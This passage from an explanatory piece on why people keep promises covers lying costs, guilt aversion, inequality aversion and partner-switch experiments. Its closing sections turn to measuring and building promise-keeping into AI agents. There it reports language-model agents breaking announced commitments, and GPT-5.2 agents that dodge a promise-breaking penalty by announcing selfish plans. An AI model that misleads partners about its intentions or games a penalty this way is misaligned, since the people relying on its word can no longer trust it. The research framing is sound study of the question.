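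If the seller accepts an offer of 50, the seller ends up with −10 and the buyer with 50. If the seller rejects it, the seller ends up with −60 and the buyer with 0. The gap is 60 either way, so rejecting costs the seller 50 kronor without making the outcome more equal. The threat would be credible only if c were above 50.

Ellingsen and Johannesson's conclusion that inequality aversion makes threats less credible holds only for the part that c contributes. With c = 20, a selfish seller can credibly threaten to reject offers up to 20. Envy raises this limit to 35, even though it halves the effect of c. If c is below 50, no amount of envy can raise the limit above 50.

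### How large was the cost?

Ellingsen and Johannesson estimate c at about 24 kronor, with a 95% interval of 4 to 44, from the difference in offers with and without buyer messages. They assume that every buyer who could send a message made a promise, and that people's α and β follow Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 distribution.

A cost of 24 doesn't fully explain why buyers kept all ten promises. Under the 1999 distribution, 30% of buyers are selfish. A selfish buyer who breaks a promise of 80 can offer a third of the money, as in the ultimatum game, and earn 60 on average instead of 20. Such a buyer keeps the promise only if c is at least 40. The cost may vary between people, or the most selfish buyers may have avoided making explicit promises. The experiment also can't show whether c is fixed or grows with the money at stake.

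### Guilt about disappointing someone

*Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) proposes that people keep promises because they feel guilty about giving others less than those others expect. This is called guilt aversion, and it is different from the guilt parameter β.

In their game, player A can take 5 dollars for each player or trust player B. If A trusts B, B can keep 14 dollars and leave A with nothing, or take 10 and roll a die that gives A 12 dollars with a probability of 5/6. Rolling is therefore worth 10 dollars to A on average. Let τ be how likely B thinks A considers a roll to be. B then believes that A expects 10τ dollars, and B's utility from not rolling is

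14 − γ × 10τ

where γ is B's sensitivity to guilt. B rolls if this is less than 10, so γτ must be above 0.4. Someone with γ = 0.6 rolls only if τ is above two thirds. If promising to roll raises τ from 50% to 80%, this person keeps the promise without any dislike of lying.

Without messages, 44% of Bs rolled. When Bs could send a message to A, 67% rolled. In a second version, where A and B each got 7 dollars if A didn't trust B, 25% rolled without messages and 49% with them. Across both versions with messages from B, 79% of Bs who promised to roll did so, compared with 33% of those who made no such promise.

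Rabin's formula for intentions would predict the opposite effect. If A believes the promise, A expects to profit by trusting B, so trusting is less of a kindness and B has less reason to repay it.

As guilt aversion predicts, Bs who rolled thought that A expected more of them. In the 5-dollar version with messages from B, they put A's confidence at 73% on average, compared with 45% for Bs who didn't roll. But a B who plans to roll for some other reason may assume that A can predict it.

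Charness and Dufwenberg also argue against a fixed cost of lying. They compared Bs who could send messages with Bs who could only receive them, and found no significant difference in how often the two groups rolled when their estimates of A's confidence were the same. But the comparison is too imprecise to rule out a fixed cost. Taken at face value, their figures imply that among Bs who estimated A's confidence at 60%, those who could make a promise rolled about 20 percentage points more often.

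### Switching partners after the promise

A promise usually binds the speaker and raises the listener's expectations at the same time. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated these effects by switching partners. Pairs of students exchanged messages, and most promised to roll if they got the chance. A computer then gave one student in each pair player B's choice, and in half the pairs it replaced the other student with someone from another pair.

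The student making the choice knew about the switch and could read the promises the new partner had received, but the partner didn't know about the switch. A partner who had received a promise therefore expected a roll whether or not the student choosing was the one who had made the promise.

*Promises and Partner-Switch* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa, 2020) repeated the test with 226 students in Rome. It used Charness and Dufwenberg's original game, in which B sends one message and A can't reply. The table shows how often students kept their promise to roll.

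| The student's partner is now | Vanberg | Di Bartolomeo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| the person they made the promise to | 73% | 74% |
| someone with another student's promise | 54% | 70% |
| someone who received no promise | 52% | 59% |

Vanberg's students kept their own promises, but other students' promises hardly affected them, although they knew that those promises had raised expectations. This supports the idea that people dislike breaking their own word, and more specifically their word to a particular person. The students in Rome instead treated another student's promise much like their own and rolled less often for someone who had received no promise, as guilt aversion predicts.

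Di Bartolomeo and colleagues suggest that Vanberg's students, who could promise each other the same thing, had made informal agreements, and that people keep agreements and one-sided promises for different reasons. This is plausible, but the two experiments also used different games, which could instead explain the different results.

### Changing expectations after the promise

In *Promises and expectations*, Ederer and Stremitzer (2017) kept the promise fixed and varied what the recipient could expect. In their experiment with 280 students, one player could send a message before the other decided whether to take part. Both players then learned whether the chance that the sender would be able to pay was 5/6 or 1/6. The full payment was 12 dollars, so the recipient could expect at most 10 dollars in the first case and 2 in the second. Only the sender then found out whether payment was possible.

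When they could pay, senders who had made a promise gave 7.08 dollars on average if payment had been likely and 6.48 if it had been unlikely. The difference was not significant among senders who had made no promise.

Expectations therefore mattered, but only a little. Senders who had promised believed that recipients expected 7.18 dollars in one case and 1.28 in the other. That difference of 5.90 dollars changed payments by 60 cents, or about 10 cents per dollar. Guilt about disappointing recipients can't explain why senders gave 6.48 dollars to people they thought expected 1.28.

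Ederer and Stremitzer propose *conditional* guilt aversion, in which a promise switches the guilt on:

U = own payoff − μγ × (how far the other's payoff falls short of what the agent thinks they expect)

Here μ is 1 if the agent made a promise and 0 if not. The paper notes that its experiment can't fully test this, because the students chose whether to promise, and those who did may already have been more prone to guilt.

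In *Promises and Opportunity Cost*, Sengupta and Vanberg (2020) think both motives contribute, and they found evidence of a third. People who had promised a fair split kept their word more often when their partner had given up 7 euros rather than 3 by trusting them, but only if the partner would learn the amount. The promisers apparently cared about their partner's regret.

A modeller who wants to describe people probably needs both a fixed c and guilt aversion in the utility function. A fixed c alone would not explain the effect of expectations in Rome and in Ederer and Stremitzer's experiment, and guilt aversion alone would not explain Vanberg's result or most of the money that Ederer and Stremitzer's senders gave.

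### Guilt aversion or inequality aversion?

People might also repay trust because they dislike having more than others. In *Guilt and Fairness*, Stringhi (2026) tested this explanation against guilt aversion in a trust game with 128 people. Player A can stop, or continue and let player B either share or take the money. For half the participants, Stringhi doubled A's payoffs and left B's unchanged. The table gives A's payoff first, in euros.

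| | A stops | A continues, B shares | A continues, B takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4, 4 | 8, 8 | 0, 11 |
| A's payoffs doubled | 8, 4 | 16, 8 | 0, 11 |

Guilt aversion predicts more sharing when A's payoffs double, because B disappoints A more by taking the money. B shares if γτ exceeds 3/8 in the original game and 3/16 in the doubled one. Inequality aversion predicts less sharing, because sharing in the doubled game leaves B 8 euros behind A. If B's α is 0.5, the β needed for B to share rises from 0.27 to 0.64.

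The share of Bs who shared fell from 44% to 20%, as inequality aversion predicts. Bs also thought A was less likely to expect sharing in the doubled game (20% instead of 35%). This would have offset most of the extra guilt, leaving guilt about the same, so it can't explain why sharing fell by more than half.

The participants exchanged no messages, so the experiment shows why people repay trust rather than why they keep promises. Envy can be the stronger motive in this game even if people also dislike breaking their word.

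### Measuring the cost in an artificial agent

An experimenter can measure c by giving an agent the same choice with and without a prior announcement. In the joint enterprise, the experimenter could tell the agent that Roberto is a program that always works hard, so that a promise can't change what the agent expects of him. The experimenter would then raise the payoffs both players get when the agent slacks, by equal amounts, until the agent switches from working hard to slacking.

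Suppose that without a promise, the agent slacks only when slacking earns it more than 7.6 points, and that after promising high effort, it slacks only above 9.6. Its penalty for breaking the promise, c, is then 2. The first threshold also gives a β of 0.2, because the agent is 3 points ahead when it slacks and 7.6 − 3 × 0.2 equals the 7 points it earns from working hard. Raising both payoffs together keeps the gap at 3. If the experimenter raised only the agent's payoff, the gap would grow and the same agent would appear to have a c of 2.5.

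With a noisy agent such as a language model, the experimenter would look for the payoff at which it slacks half the time. A language model may choose an action just because its prompt mentions it. To check for this, the experimenter could add a version in which the words "high effort" appear as another player's announcement.

A program like this Roberto has no expectations that the agent could disappoint. To measure guilt aversion as well, the experimenter could use a partner that has already worked hard and is counting on the agent. The experimenter could then compare how the agent behaves when its promise reached the partner with how it behaves when it knows the promise got lost.

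Experimenters can also make a comparison with models that is impossible with people. After a model writes a promise, they can copy the conversation, delete the promise from one copy, and ask the model to choose in both. Any difference between the two choices can't be due to cooperative agents being more likely to make promises, because the same agent made the promise in both cases.

Existing experiments come close to this test. In Shi and colleagues' April study, the standard prompt includes a line with the model's announcement, and removing that line would provide the missing baseline. The private plans they recorded in July can't serve as a baseline, because the agents made them knowing they would have to announce something.

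The April results show why one measurement isn't enough. In Public Goods, Qwen3-30B kept promises even when breaking them would have earned it 3.5 more points. If it was otherwise selfish and wasn't just copying a number, its c must have been at least 3.5. But in El Farol it sometimes broke promises when keeping them would have earned it more, and no positive c can explain why a selfish agent would do that.

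### Building the cost into an agent

A designer can subtract c from a learning agent's reward whenever its action differs from its announcement. Shi and colleagues propose that future work test penalties for inconsistency. *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2020) takes a related approach by giving learning agents guilt aversion. An agent averse only to this kind of guilt needs an estimate of what its partner expects, and a promise matters to it only by changing that estimate.

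The c an agent needs to keep a promise depends on its other preferences. Suppose five players have all promised to contribute 5 tokens in Public Goods. An agent that breaks its promise gains 3.5 points and ends up 5 points ahead of the others, so it keeps the promise if c is above 3.5 − 5β. A selfish agent (β = 0) needs a c above 3.5, but one with β = 0.5 needs only a c above 1.

A fixed penalty also encourages a selfish agent to break its promise completely. If the agent breaks a promise to contribute 5 tokens, it contributes none, because the penalty is the same as for contributing 4. A penalty of more than 0.7 points for each missing token would make it contribute all 5.

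Neither kind of penalty makes an agent promise to cooperate. An agent can avoid either one by announcing that it will keep its tokens and then keeping them, much as the GPT-5.2 agents did by the end of the July study.

A penalty for breaking promises can do harm. In the earlier fishing example, the agent can save the lake and earn 1 point by catching 1 fish instead of the 2 it announced. A selfish agent with c = 2 would catch 2 as promised, and everyone would get nothing. A designer could prevent this by applying the penalty only when breaking the promise harms someone who relied on it.
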